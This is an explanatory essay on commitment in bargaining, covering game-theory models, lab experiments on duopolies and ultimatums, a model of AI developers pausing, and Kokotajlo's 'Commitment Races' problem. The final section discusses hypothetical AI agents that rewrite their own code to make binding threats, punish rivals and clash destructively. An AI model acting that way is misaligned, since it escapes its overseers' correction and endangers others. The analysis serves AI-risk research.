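News can also arrive on time but be hard to interpret. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) considers a claimant who takes part of a disputed resource and a responder who must accept the claim or fight it. If the responder fights, both get nothing. The responder sees only a noisy signal of how much the claimant has taken. For instance, a government may see a rival building on a contested island without knowing whether the installation is civilian or military.

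The claimant and the responder know each other's preferences, yet they sometimes fight. If the responder always accepted, the claimant could take more than the whole resource, and the responder would be better off fighting. The responder therefore has to reject claims that look too large. In the equilibrium with the least fighting, the claimant takes exactly the whole resource, and the responder fights if its signal of the claim's size is above a threshold. The claimant could avoid fights by taking slightly less if the responder could see the claim clearly, but announcing a smaller claim wouldn't be believable.

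The chance of a fight depends on how noisy the signal is. If the error in the signal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one tenth of the resource, Wolitzky's formula gives a 4.5% chance of a fight. If the standard deviation is half the resource, the chance is about 30%. The chance approaches zero as the signal becomes perfectly clear.

When both sides take turns making claims, each does better if its own claims are clear to the other and the other's claims are unclear to it. Wolitzky suggests that a firm may gain from skilled lawyers who write clear contracts and a chief executive too busy to study counteroffers. Similarly, in the case of the two drivers, Alice wins more often than Bob if news of her commitment travels faster than news of his. Schelling had noticed that it helps to be known to be unreachable, because nobody can then deter you from committing.

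### A laboratory test with 12 euros

In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) tested how people use commitments when bargaining over 12 euros. A proposer offered the responder a whole number of euros and kept the rest if the responder accepted. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

The experiment had three treatments. In the ultimatum treatment, the responder secretly set the smallest offer they would accept while the proposer chose an offer. In the unilateral treatment, the proposer saw the responder's minimum first, and the responder couldn't lower it later. In the simultaneous treatment, each player set a binding minimum for themselves before seeing the other's, and then the proposer made an offer. All commitments were free and certain to hold.

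If people care only about their own money, the proposer should keep all 12 euros in the ultimatum treatment, because the responder gains nothing by refusing a small offer. In the unilateral treatment, the responder should commit to 10 euros, which leaves the proposer with 2 euros, the same as in an impasse.

The simultaneous treatment has many equilibria, including any two commitments that add up to exactly 12 euros and leave the proposer at least 2. But a proposer who is at all unsure what the responder will do should not commit, because a proposer who waits can see the responder's commitment and offer exactly that amount. The responder should then commit to 10 euros, as in the unilateral treatment. Chlaß and Miettinen therefore predicted no impasses in any treatment.

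They ran the experiment in Jena, Germany, with 288 students, 96 in each treatment. Each student kept the same role for 16 rounds and met a new partner every time. After each round, both partners learned what had happened.

Responders committed much less aggressively than predicted. Most committed to about half the money, and none committed to 10 euros. By contrast, experienced proposers in the ultimatum treatment usually tried to keep more than half. Proposers in the simultaneous treatment also committed, although they had nothing to gain by it. By the later rounds of that treatment, almost all commitments on both sides were for 5 or 6 euros.

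Being able to commit still helped responders. In the last round, they earned an estimated 2.3 euros more in the unilateral treatment and 2.4 euros more in the simultaneous treatment than in the ultimatum treatment. Proposers' earnings didn't differ significantly from those in the ultimatum treatment. Over all rounds of the unilateral treatment, the two roles earned about the same, so responders didn't get the large advantage that theory predicted.

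Agreements also became more common. By the last round, the agreement rate was higher than in the ultimatum treatment by about 21 percentage points in the unilateral treatment and about 26 in the simultaneous treatment. In late rounds, negotiators in both commitment treatments lost almost none of the available money, while those in the ultimatum treatment still lost a substantial amount to rejected offers.

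Chlaß and Miettinen argue that a preference for equal payoffs can't explain all of this, since proposers in the ultimatum treatment were much greedier than responders in the unilateral one. Reciprocity fits the results better. Suppose a proposer resents any commitment that rules out an even split, and loses 2 euros' worth of satisfaction for every 3 euros the responder receives. If the responder commits to 7 euros, the proposer would keep 5 but resents the responder's 7 enough to prefer an impasse. If the responder commits to 6, an even split is still possible, so the proposer feels no resentment and agrees. The results also fit a concern for equal opportunities, meaning that people care how much freedom of choice each side has.

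These results don't refute the prediction that clashes occur with probability q², because every commitment in the experiment was certain to hold. The even split was also unusually obvious, and the students had 16 rounds to learn what others would do. By the end, they could predict a stranger's unseen commitment well enough to avoid a clash. Negotiators who meet only once, or who disagree about what would be fair, may not be able to do this.

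### What happens when the news arrives

The ultimatum and unilateral treatments nearly compare late news with timely news, though for only one side's commitment. In both, the responder set a binding minimum at the start. In the ultimatum treatment, the proposer learned of it too late to adjust the offer. In the unilateral treatment, where the proposer could see it in time, responders set minimums about 2.7 euros higher by the last round, yet more pairs reached agreement.

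In the simultaneous treatment, each side learned of the other's commitment only after making its own. Responders committed to about 0.34 euros less than in the unilateral treatment, where the proposer couldn't commit. This suggests that the risk of a clash made them slightly more cautious.

Chlaß and Miettinen describe a related experiment by Chen, Wang and Zong (2024), *Pre-commitment in bargaining with endogenous credibility*, which found no such caution. Responders chose a minimum and the cost they would pay for accepting less. If the cost was too low, the commitment was only partial, because the responder would still gain by backing down. Proposers conceded more to credible commitments, but responders often chose partial ones anyway.

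Proposers in that experiment could also commit, and Chen and colleagues varied whether responders learned of this before making their own commitments. The responders acted the same either way. If negotiators ignore news even when it arrives in time, making it arrive sooner will not prevent clashes. But a responder who loses little by backing down has less reason to pay attention to such news than Bob, who can't put his wheel back.

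Neither experiment lets people choose when to commit, so neither can show whether they would hurry to be first. Both experiments also compare only news that arrives before a decision with news that arrives after it. To measure the effect of a delay like the one between Alice and Bob, an experimenter could let both sides commit whenever they liked and show each side the other's commitment a few seconds late.

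## Firms that choose when to commit and when to stop

Economists have also run experiments in which people act as two firms, rather than two negotiators, and choose when to commit. The usual setting is a duopoly, a market with two sellers, where the price falls as their total output rises.

### Why a firm wants to go first

*To commit or not to commit* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 1999) uses a market in which the price is 30 minus total output and each unit costs 6 to make. If two firms, Elm and Fir, choose their outputs at the same time, each makes 8 units. The price is 14, each firm earns 64, and neither could earn more by changing only its own output. Economists call this the Cournot outcome.

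Now suppose Elm commits to an output and Fir sees it before choosing its own. Fir's most profitable reply to an output of q is 12 − q/2, so Fir makes less when Elm makes more. Elm earns the most by making 12. Fir then makes 6, the price is 12, and Elm earns 72 while Fir earns 36. Economists call Elm the Stackelberg leader and Fir the follower.

Elm gains from committing to 12 only if Fir learns of the commitment in time. If Fir goes ahead with 8, Elm earns 48. If Fir has also committed to 12, the price drops to 6 and neither firm earns anything. The table gives Elm's earnings first and assumes that a firm that waits makes its best reply.

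| | Fir commits to 12 | Fir waits |
|---|---|---|
| Elm commits to 12 | 0, 0 | 72, 36 |
| Elm waits | 36, 72 | 64, 64 |

This game has the same structure as Chicken, with lower stakes. By committing instead of waiting, Elm earns 8 more if Fir waits and 36 less if Fir commits. Elm should therefore commit only if the probability that Fir commits is below 8/44, or about 18%. If one firm leads successfully, the two earn 108 in total, compared with 128 if both wait.

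### Two periods in which to commit

Hamilton and Slutsky (1990) gave both firms the chance to lead. Their game has two periods, and each firm produces in only one of them. A firm that waits until the second sees what its rival did in the first, but a firm that commits in the first doesn't know whether its rival is doing the same. The first period is therefore like an interval shorter than the news delay between Alice and Bob, since two commitments made within it count as simultaneous whichever came first.

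If the firms don't choose at random, the game has three equilibria. Elm can lead, Fir can lead, or both can commit to 8 in the first period. Hamilton and Slutsky set the third aside because a firm never does worse by waiting than by committing to 8, and does better by waiting if its rival has committed to any other amount. They concluded that one firm would lead and the other would follow. If the firms are identical, the theory doesn't predict which one will lead.

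Van Damme and Hurkens argue in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (1996) that a difference in costs could determine which firm leads. Suppose Elm's cost stays at 6 per unit but Fir's is 8. The paper's formulas give the following earnings.

| | Elm (cost 6) | Fir (cost 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Output as leader | 13 | 10 |
| Earnings as leader | 84.5 | 50.0 |
| Earnings if both wait | 75.1 | 44.4 |
| Earnings as follower | 49.0 | 20.3 |
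| Earnings if both commit to their leader outputs | 13.0 | −10.0 |

Given these numbers, Elm should commit if it thinks the probability that Fir commits is below 20.7%. Fir's limit is 15.5%. Elm can accept more risk, so it is more likely to commit if each firm is unsure which of them will lead. This reasoning uses risk dominance, a criterion that selects the less risky of two equilibria when players are unsure which to expect. In a game where two players each have two choices, applying the criterion means comparing their limits.

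The firms can choose any output, however, and comparing only two choices can give the wrong answer in a larger game. Van Damme and Hurkens therefore analysed the whole game, using a procedure that starts from each firm's rough guess about the other and gradually adjusts both guesses until they are consistent. They found that the low-cost firm still leads, and that a firm has more reason to wait if it is unsure how much an early rival would produce, because waiting lets it adjust its output to whatever it sees.

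In some contests, one rival wants to move first and the other wants to move second. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) describes earlier work on rivals who spend effort to win a prize. Both the favourite and the underdog would rather go first than move at the same time, but the favourite would most like to go second, while the underdog would most like to go first. If both can choose their timing, the underdog moves first and they don't race to commit.

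### What people do in the laboratory

Huck and colleagues tested Hamilton and Slutsky's game with 70 students at Humboldt University in Berlin. Each student played a randomly chosen partner in every round and saw afterwards what both had done. Thirty students could choose any whole-number output from 3 to 15 and played for 30 rounds. The other 40 could choose only 6, 8 or 12 and played for 10 rounds. In the table, a "large output" means 10 or 12 in the first version and 12 in the second.

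| | 13 possible outputs | 3 possible outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions to commit early | 61% | 34% |
| Markets where one firm commits to a large output and the other makes its best reply | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| Markets where one firm commits to a large output and the other makes more than its best reply | 9.7% | 8.5% |
| Markets where both firms commit early to large outputs | 4.7% | 0% |
| Markets where both firms make 8 | 14.4% | 45.0% |

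The predicted outcome, with one leader and one compliant follower, was rare in both versions. In the version with more outputs, students who committed early to an output of 12 averaged 32.5, compared with 59.4 for those who committed to 8 and 53.5 for those who waited.

Leaders did badly partly because followers punished them. On 27 occasions in the smaller version, one student committed to 12 while the partner waited. The partner's best reply was 6, but partners chose it only 10 times. They made 8 on another 14 occasions, earning 4 less than the best reply would have given them and leaving the leader with 24 less. On the other three, they made 12, which left both with nothing. In the larger version, followers became less willing to give way as they gained experience. In the second half of the session, they produced about 0.44 units more for each extra unit the leader made, although they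 would have earned most by producing half a unit less.

Many of these followers refused to give in to the other side's commitment even though they had full and timely news of it, so faster news alone can't prevent that kind of conflict. But they lost little by refusing. Bob would have to give up 80 points to punish Alice, while a student had to give up 4 to cut a leader's earnings by a third.

Limited reasoning may also explain part of the pattern. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013) applied a model in which players differ in how many steps of reasoning they take about each other's choices. With a realistic average number of steps, the model rules out the leader-and-follower equilibria. It produces Cournot outcomes, some waiting, and first movers who commit to more than 8 but less than 12.

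The cost difference helped less than the theory suggests. Fonseca, Huck and Normann (2005), in *Playing Cournot although they shouldn't*, used the costs of 6 and 8 from the example above and observed 300 markets. The low-cost firm led in 94 of them and the high-cost firm in 53. Both committed early in 107, and both waited in 46. In total, the low-cost firm committed early in 201 markets and the high-cost firm in 160, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Low-cost firms that committed early produced 9.0 units on average, the Cournot output, and only 16 of the 201 chose the leader's output of 13.

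Fonseca and colleagues suggest that the students had too little to gain by waiting. When both firms committed early, a firm that had instead waited and made its best reply would have earned about 12.5% more, or £0.35 in real money. This is a reason not to read too much into how often the students committed early, since people may take more care when a clash would ruin them.

### Announcing the timing first

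Hamilton and Slutsky also described a game in which each firm first announces the period in which it will produce. The firms then choose their outputs in the announced order. If both announce the first period, each knows that the other is about to commit too, so both make 8 instead of 12. In theory, news about timing is enough to prevent a clash, even if neither firm has seen the other's output.

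Both firms should announce the first period. If Fir announces the second period, Elm earns 72 by going first and 64 by waiting. If Fir announces the first, Elm earns 64 by moving at the same time and 36 by waiting.

Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2006), in *Endogenous timing in duopoly*, tested this with another 70 students at Royal Holloway, University of London. When students had a new partner in each round, the share choosing the first period rose from 57% in the first ten rounds to 72% in the last ten. In pairs that stayed together for all 30 rounds, the share remained at about half.

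The results with changing partners were close to those from the Berlin experiment, where students committed early 56% of the time in the first ten rounds and 62% in the last ten. Yet the theory predicts that both firms will commit early in one game and that only one firm will in the other. Fonseca and colleagues attribute part of the difference between prediction and behaviour to leaders' low earnings. In the last ten rounds, leaders earned 48.7 on average, while students who both chose the first period earned 56.2. Given how followers behaved, a student did best by choosing the same period as the partner.

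Some students also seem to have waited just to see what the other would do. In a later experiment with price-setting firms, Fonseca (2019, *Endogenous Price Leadership with Asymmetric Costs*) found that the most common outcome was for both firms to delay, and suggested the same motive. If people generally prefer to see what a rival does before they act, they will race to commit less often than the theory predicts.

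### When the follower may see the wrong thing

So far, any news a follower gets of the leader's output has been accurate. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and Observability in Games*, found that even a slight chance of error in that news can remove the advantage of going first.

To see why, suppose that Elm always moves first and chooses 8 or 12, and that Fir replies with 6 or 8. Both firms' costs are 6 again. Fir gets a report of Elm's output that is wrong 1% of the time. If Fir is certain that Elm makes 12, it will make 6 whatever report it gets, because it will treat a report of 8 as a mistake. But if Fir always makes 6, Elm does better to make 8 and earn 80 instead of 72. So Elm can't be certain to make 12 in any equilibrium. If neither firm chooses at random, the only equilibrium is for both to make 8, as if they had moved at the same time.

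Van Damme and Hurkens replied in 1997 that such games also have an equilibrium in which the leader keeps nearly all of its advantage, though it sometimes has to choose at random. In the example, Elm makes 12 with probability 99% and 8 with probability 1%. A report of 8 is now as likely to be true as false, so Fir can't dismiss it. Fir replies to it with 8 about half the time, which makes Elm indifferent between its two outputs. Elm averages 71.9, and this approaches 72 as errors become rarer.

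In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) ran laboratory experiments on three versions of a game like one of Bagwell's, varying how reliable the follower's signal was. Experienced players didn't behave as Bagwell predicted, and their choices gave some support to the equilibrium of van Damme and Hurkens. The published paper covers four versions of the game and again reports no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

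Bagwell's argument relies on noise, not delay. A noisy report may be false, so the follower has to weigh it against what it already expected. Proof that arrives late is still conclusive, so Bob is uncertain only while he has heard nothing. Once he sees that Alice's wheel is gone, he has no reason to doubt that she has committed.

In Bagwell's equilibrium, noise removes the advantage of going first, so the firms have no reason to race and don't clash. With delay, they still have a reason to race, and there is an added risk that both will commit. Noise can cause conflict in other settings, however, such as Wolitzky's model, in which a responder can't tell how much of a disputed resource the other side has claimed.

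### When looking costs something

Morgan and Várdy consider a follower who can see the leader's move perfectly but has to pay to look. Suppose Elm and Fir are lobbying for a government contract. Elm spends first, and Fir can pay one cent to find out how much. If Fir can work out Elm's best plan, it already knows how much Elm spent and won't pay the cent. Elm then has no reason to choose its spending with Fir's reaction in mind. Both firms spend what they would have spent if they had moved at the same time, so Elm gains nothing by committing first.

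Looking could be worthwhile if Elm chose its spending at random, but Elm would never be willing to do so in the contests that Morgan and Várdy study, because it always has a single best amount to spend.

The result changes if the follower can see how well the leader's effort has worked. In a long jump contest, the second jumper can't work out the first jumper's distance in advance, because it depends on luck as well as effort. If finding out the distance takes little enough effort, the second jumper will do so, and the first jumper keeps the whole advantage of going first.

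Alice and Bob are closer to the long jumpers in this respect. Bob can't predict when Alice will get an opening, so he has a reason to keep watching her car. If he knew that she always threw out her steering wheel at a fixed moment, he would already know that she was committed and wouldn't need to watch.

### Two AI developers that would rather stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that are developing a dangerous technology. Each firm can commit to stop for good, and each would like both of them to do so. In Chicken and in the duopoly, by contrast, each party wants to commit while the other gives way.

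The motivating example is AI. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, tentatively said that he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

In the model, both firms advance at the same speed until they stop. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, and the rate at which disasters occur depends on the more advanced of the two technologies. If only one firm stops, it keeps what it has built but falls behind, and the risk of disaster continues.

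Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. A firm wants to develop a little longer if the proportional rate at which its profits grow is higher than the rate at which the disaster arrives. In one of the paper's examples, the firms compete for shares of a growing prize. When they are level, more development raises a firm's profits at a proportional rate of 0.8 per unit of time. The disaster rate starts at 0.2 and reaches 0.8 after about 3.5 units. No equilibrium takes the technology beyond that point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If the firms split the prize equally regardless of which was ahead, they would stop after about 1.0 unit.

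Now suppose that proof that a firm has stopped reaches its rival after a random delay. The proof is conclusive, but a firm that has received none can't tell whether its rival is still developing or has stopped and the news is on its way. A firm that stops first falls further behind until its rival finds out, so each would prefer to stop second, and the race to commit becomes a war of attrition.

In the paper's main example, both firms would prefer a joint stop from the start. While development continues, the disaster takes one unit of time to arrive on average. If a firm currently earns 1 per unit of time, its future is worth 10 if both firms stop now, 1.18 if both continue forever, and 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does.

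If both firms are known to be rational, fast news helps. When the average delay is longer than 15 units, there is an equilibrium in which both firms continue until disaster strikes. With a shorter delay, they stop in every equilibrium. The reward for stopping second shrinks as the delay gets shorter, while the damage from continuing together does not. Fudenberg and Koh take as a limit the furthest the firms could go in equilibrium if each saw the other stop immediately. If news is fast enough, the firms pass that limit on average by an amount at most proportional to the delay.

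### Why faster proof can make things worse

The effect of delay is less straightforward when each firm suspects that its rival may never stop. Fudenberg and Koh call a rival that never stops a "crazy type", and they call the probability each firm assigns to its rival not being one "perceived rationality". They find that the outcome depends on which of three zones this probability falls into.

In the low zone, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because a firm that stops is too likely to be stopping alone. In the middle zone, rational firms stop immediately in one equilibrium, and nobody ever stops in another. In the high zone, a firm is willing to stop first, which limits how often two rational firms can race forever. For instance, if the odds that the rival is rational are twice those needed to enter the high zone, two rational firms race forever at most a quarter of the time.

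In the example, with an average delay of 2 units, the middle zone runs from a probability of 8.7% to 17.4%. These probabilities are low because a joint stop is worth so much more than continuing that even a small chance of the rival stopping justifies some risk.

Changing the delay moves both boundaries. The table uses the paper's formulas to show what different plans are worth to a firm that thinks its rival has an 8.3% chance of being rational. In the second and third columns, a rational rival stops at an agreed moment, while in the last two it continues until it has proof that the firm has stopped.

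| Average delay | Stop at the agreed moment | Wait for proof, then stop | Stop first | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When the average delay is 4, a firm does better to stop at the agreed moment than to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so rational firms can stop together. At a delay of 1, waiting for proof is better, so each firm would let the agreed moment pass and the agreement fails. Stopping first is still worse than never stopping, so both continue until the disaster. At a delay of 0.5, stopping first becomes better than never stopping.

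A firm that waits for proof that its rival has stopped won't fall behind if the rival never stops. But if the rival has stopped as agreed, waiting prolongs the danger until the news arrives. A firm with a rational rival gets 10 by stopping on time. If it waits for proof, it gets only 4.1 when the average delay is 4, but 8.1 when the average delay is 0.5. With the shorter delay, the loss is small enough that the protection is worth it.

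Late proof therefore affects the two firms in the opposite way from Alice and Bob. Alice and Bob each want the other to hold back, and because the news is late, they commit when they would otherwise have given way. The firms want to commit together, and the delay removes an excuse for holding back.

In this example, rational firms can stop together when the average delay is longer than about 2.3 units, and a firm is willing to stop first when the delay is shorter than about 0.56 units. Between those values, every equilibrium leads to disaster. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm if it shortened the delay from 3 units to 1.

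Slow proof makes a joint stop possible but doesn't ensure one. At a delay of 4, never stopping is also an equilibrium, and the firms still need some way to settle on when to stop and to expect each other to keep to it. Even with very fast proof, at a delay of 0.5, the paper's result guarantees only that two rational firms race forever at most about 90% of the time. With instant proof, that limit falls to about 30%.

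The model also treats stopping as irreversible because a firm would find it very costly to rebuild its teams and infrastructure. If a firm could restart after finding that its rival had continued, it would risk less by stopping first, but its rival would have less reason to trust that the stop would last. Fudenberg and Koh leave that problem for later work. A firm in the model also cannot announce a stop and withdraw it before a deadline, which the Boomerang protocol would allow.

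## AI agents that commit before they learn about each other

Unlike the drivers, negotiators and firms, an AI agent might commit before it knows who it will be dealing with. It could rewrite part of its own code years before it learned that a rival existed, and the change would still bind it when the two met. Kokotajlo was mainly thinking of such cases.

### Why an agent may prefer not to know

*The Commitment Races problem* is about agents that choose their actions entirely by the expected consequences. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists, in a narrow sense of the word. Such an agent doesn't care how it came to face its present options, so if a rival has deliberately made resistance worse for it than surrender, it surrenders. Kokotajlo therefore calls these agents cowards. He also calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate.

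Suppose two AIs, Garnet and Hazel, will each adapt if they learn that the other has made a credible commitment. Each therefore has a reason to commit before it learns more about the other, even though it would choose more wisely later.

Kokotajlo uses "first" to mean first in an agent's own order of learning and choosing, not first by the clock. An agent yields only to commitments it already knows about. If Hazel commits in 2030 and Garnet in 2035, and they discover each other in 2040, they clash even though Hazel committed earlier, because Garnet didn't know about Hazel's commitment and had no reason to hold back.

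An agent can also learn of a commitment by working out what its rival is likely to do. Kokotajlo worries particularly about acausal bargaining, in which agents never communicate and affect each other only through such predictions. Because thinking about a rival can have the same effect as receiving news of its commitment, these agents are under pressure to commit before thinking very hard.

Kokotajlo argues that AI agents might make commitments before they are clever enough to see the danger and choose something more sensible. They would all benefit from learning more first, but each would gain by committing a little earlier than the rest. Threats and costly fights are rare among people today, but he points out that an AI could bind itself just by altering its code, and that others might find its commitments easier to believe. Some AIs might also be hard to retaliate against or have little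 reputation to lose. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and suggests imagining how badly this would have gone if she had been able to make binding commitments. Still, he isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

### Two standards of fairness

In Kokotajlo's example of a disaster, two AIs think about game theory for a while and then alter themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. But they define bullying slightly differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, and the other to any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

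Both solutions are well-known proposals for a fair bargain. Nash's solution picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Kokotajlo's example has no numbers, but it's easy to choose some for which the two solutions disagree.

Suppose Garnet and Hazel have to divide 100 units of computing power and get nothing if they fail to agree. Garnet can use all 100, but Hazel can use only 50. Nash's solution is the split that maximizes the product of their gains, which is 50 each. That product is 2,500, compared with 2,400 if Garnet gets 60 and Hazel gets 40, and 2,000 if Garnet gets 40 and Hazel gets 60, because Hazel can't use the last ten units. The even split gives Hazel everything it can use but gives Garnet only half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead gives each of them two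 thirds of the most it could use.

| | Garnet's share | Hazel's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 66.7 | 33.3 |

If Garnet has bound itself to the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard and Hazel to Nash's, they claim 116.7 units between them, and each regards the other as a bully it has vowed to punish. If they had picked the opposite standards, they would have claimed only 83.3 units, leaving some unclaimed. If Hazel could use all 100 units, both standards would give an even split, and it wouldn't matter who had picked which. An AI that adopts a standard before it knows what it will be dividing, or with whom, can't tell which of these situations it will face.

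### Refusing some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that only agents that respond foolishly to commitments get into commitment races. His example is the Ultimatum Game, in which two players can share $10 but get nothing if they don't agree. He considers $5 fair. If somebody has committed to demanding $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demander averages slightly less than the $5 they would get by asking for the fair amount. He would accept a $9 demand slightly less than 5/9 of the time, so that demander would gain nothing either.

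Committing earlier doesn't help the demander, because Yudkowsky's answer depends on the size of the demand and not on who committed first. But when the demand is $6, this policy gets Yudkowsky about $3.33 on average, less than the $4 he would get by always agreeing.

The same idea works in Chicken, though the losses can be larger. Suppose Alice and Bob consider it fair to toss a coin to decide who Swerves, giving each an average payoff of −5. If Bob sees that Alice has thrown out her wheel, he Swerves with a probability slightly below 86.4% and otherwise drives straight at her. Alice then averages slightly less than she would from the coin toss, so she would keep her wheel if she knew Bob's policy. If she throws it out without knowing his policy, they crash nearly 14% of the time, even though Bob got the news promptly. He then averages −30.9, instead of the −20 he would get by always Swerving.

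Disagreement about fairness is a harder test of Yudkowsky's policy. Suppose each player in the Ultimatum Game believes that their own fair share is $6, which leaves $4 for the other. The player who makes the demand asks for $6. The other accepts with a probability just under 4/6, so the demander averages no more than $4. About a third of these deals fail, although both players are following the policy and neither is trying to exploit the other. The table shows the results for different beliefs, ignoring the slight reduction in the probability.

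| What each considers its own fair share | Deals that fail | Average for the one who demands | Average for the one who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 0% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $5.50 | 18% | $4.50 | $3.68 |
| $6.00 | 33% | $4.00 | $2.67 |
| $7.00 | 57% | $3.00 | $1.29 |

This is still much better than two rigid vows, under which all of these deals would fail unless both sides wanted exactly half. It would also help Garnet and Hazel. If Hazel demanded 50 units, Garnet would accept two thirds of the time, and if Garnet demanded 66.7, Hazel would accept three quarters of the time. But the policy does little to bring their standards closer together, because it cancels the gain from a high demand almost exactly. A player who asks for $6 and averages just under $4 has hardly any reason to ask for $4 instead.

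### A rival that has already decided

Yudkowsky's policy deters a demand only if the agent making it expects to face that policy. One reply in the comments was that the other side may have committed because of benefits it expected, and that it won't adjust when those benefits fail to appear. It then looks as if it is hurting both parties for nothing, but committing may have been a reasonable bet at the time.

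How reasonable it is to commit to a high demand depends on how many agents give in. Suppose that 80% of the time, agents following Yudkowsky's policy accept a demand for $6. The demander then averages $4.80 against them and gets $6 from agents that always give in. Committing to demand $6 therefore beats asking for $5 if more than one in six of the agents it meets always give in. The rest will still refuse a fifth of the time, and the demander will be unable to back down.

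A rival could also apply the same trick one level up, by punishing Yudkowsky in proportion to how far his view of a fair share is from its own. This would give him a reason to adopt its standard. Yudkowsky answered that he doesn't expect sufficiently smart agents to play a game in which whoever reasons at the higher level gets $9. He expects them to behave so that nobody has a reason to try. The commenter accepted that a superintelligence could do this, but asked why most of them would, since doing so already presupposes a shared idea of fairness.

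The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar deadlock in 1984, in a passage that a reader of *The Commitment Races problem* quotes. Two people share a desert island. One has a bomb and has made himself someone who always carries out his threats, which lets him enslave the other. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. This works at first because the bomb's owner knows about the change. Then the owner briefly forgets and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The other man ignores the threat, the owner carries it out, and both die. Each man had a good reason to change himself, but the slave's change protected him only while the bomb's owner remembered it.

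Kokotajlo agreed with much of Yudkowsky's reply. He thought agents worth calling rational would probably handle these cases well, but he wasn't confident that the AIs people build would be that rational. In a later, more hopeful comment, he expected AIs to manage such conflicts considerably better than humans do, and he thought humans manage them fairly well. He pointed out that most people would pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is not a major problem, because governments suppress it.

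He also gave reasons to think that few real agents would be pure consequentialists. Humans and AIs both start out with learned or inherited defences against exploitation, and the more agents have them, the less anyone gains by bullying. An AI could also decide not to think in detail about what hostile agents might commit to until it had found a good way to bargain.

Another commenter doubted this optimism, arguing that humans are bad at resisting threats and that AIs might learn this weakness from them. Kokotajlo conceded that AIs that defer to humans would be about as competent as those humans. Much of his remaining worry was about this case, and he still treated commitment races as one of his main priorities.

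### Deciding before learning

Some decision theorists propose a more general answer, which is to make agents updateless. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything about its situation, even when what it has since learned makes another action look better. The standard example is a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, a stranger asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just costs you $100, so an ordinary agent refuses, but an updateless agent still pays.

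An updateless agent doesn't need to bind itself, as a driver in a game of chicken might by throwing out the steering wheel, because it already acts as it would have wanted to commit itself to acting. It also seems to have no reason to hurry, since it can learn everything about its rival without letting the information change its behaviour. Those who think updatelessness removes the race add that the agent's policy can respond to some kinds of information and ignore others, and that two such agents might both settle on a rule like tossing a coin.

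Their opponents say that the race has only moved. The best policy depends on the agent's starting beliefs, and two agents may start with incompatible ones. Suppose that Alice and Bob must each choose one of two policies before the drive. A stubborn driver always Dares. A responsive driver Swerves for a stubborn one, and two responsive drivers toss a coin, for an average payoff of −5 each. If Bob starts out 90% sure that Alice is responsive, he expects −1 from being stubborn and −6.5 from being responsive, so he chooses to be stubborn. If Alice starts with the same belief about him, she does too, and they crash every time.

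Had each been only 80% sure, being responsive would have been worth −8 and being stubborn −12, and they would never have crashed. Being stubborn becomes the better policy above about 84%. Prompt news makes no difference in either case. If Bob is updateless, he drives on even if he sees from the first second that Alice is stubborn, because his policy was the best one given what he believed at the start. Shortening the news delay therefore prevents clashes between ordinary drivers but may not prevent any between updateless ones.

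An updateless agent can try to avoid this by deciding in advance to respond to whatever it learns about its rival. But a rival that knows about this policy can exploit it by being stubborn, which is the original problem. The agent has to decide which information to act on while it still knows little, and a bad choice is hard to correct. Kokotajlo considers becoming updateless a particularly important example of the race, because it amounts to making a great many commitments at once and agents have strong incentives to do it early. He resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and was later glad that he hadn't been able to bind himself to it. A commenter who had devised versions of updateless decision theory wrote that he had been thinking about commitment races off and on since 2009 without much progress, and wasn't sure a good solution exists even in theory.

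### Is there any hurry?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argues that agents don't need to rush to commit. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) It accepts that an agent should commit before it reads the other side's commitment. But an agent that reads others' commitments by simulating them can decide when to start the simulation. Until then, it can think for as long as it likes, unless it becomes so complex that others can no longer simulate it and read its own commitment.

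Both sides would still be committing blindly, so the post suggests commitments that do limited damage if they conflict. Suppose two AIs each commit to a share of a pie. If each claims 49%, both get what they claimed. If each claims 51%, they split the pie equally, and then each destroys whatever the other has above 49%. Each then destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share falls below 51%. This increases the other's shortfall and so causes more destruction, but the process converges, leaving each with 47%.

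The two AIs lose 6 points in total because their claims overlap by 2. In general, they lose three times the overlap, so two AIs that each claimed 60% would end up with 20% each, and two that each claimed two thirds would have nothing left. The method depends on the AIs guessing each other's claims fairly accurately. The extra punishment is meant to discourage wild claims. Without it, an AI could claim 70% in the hope that the other had asked for only 30%, and would still keep 49% if it was wrong.

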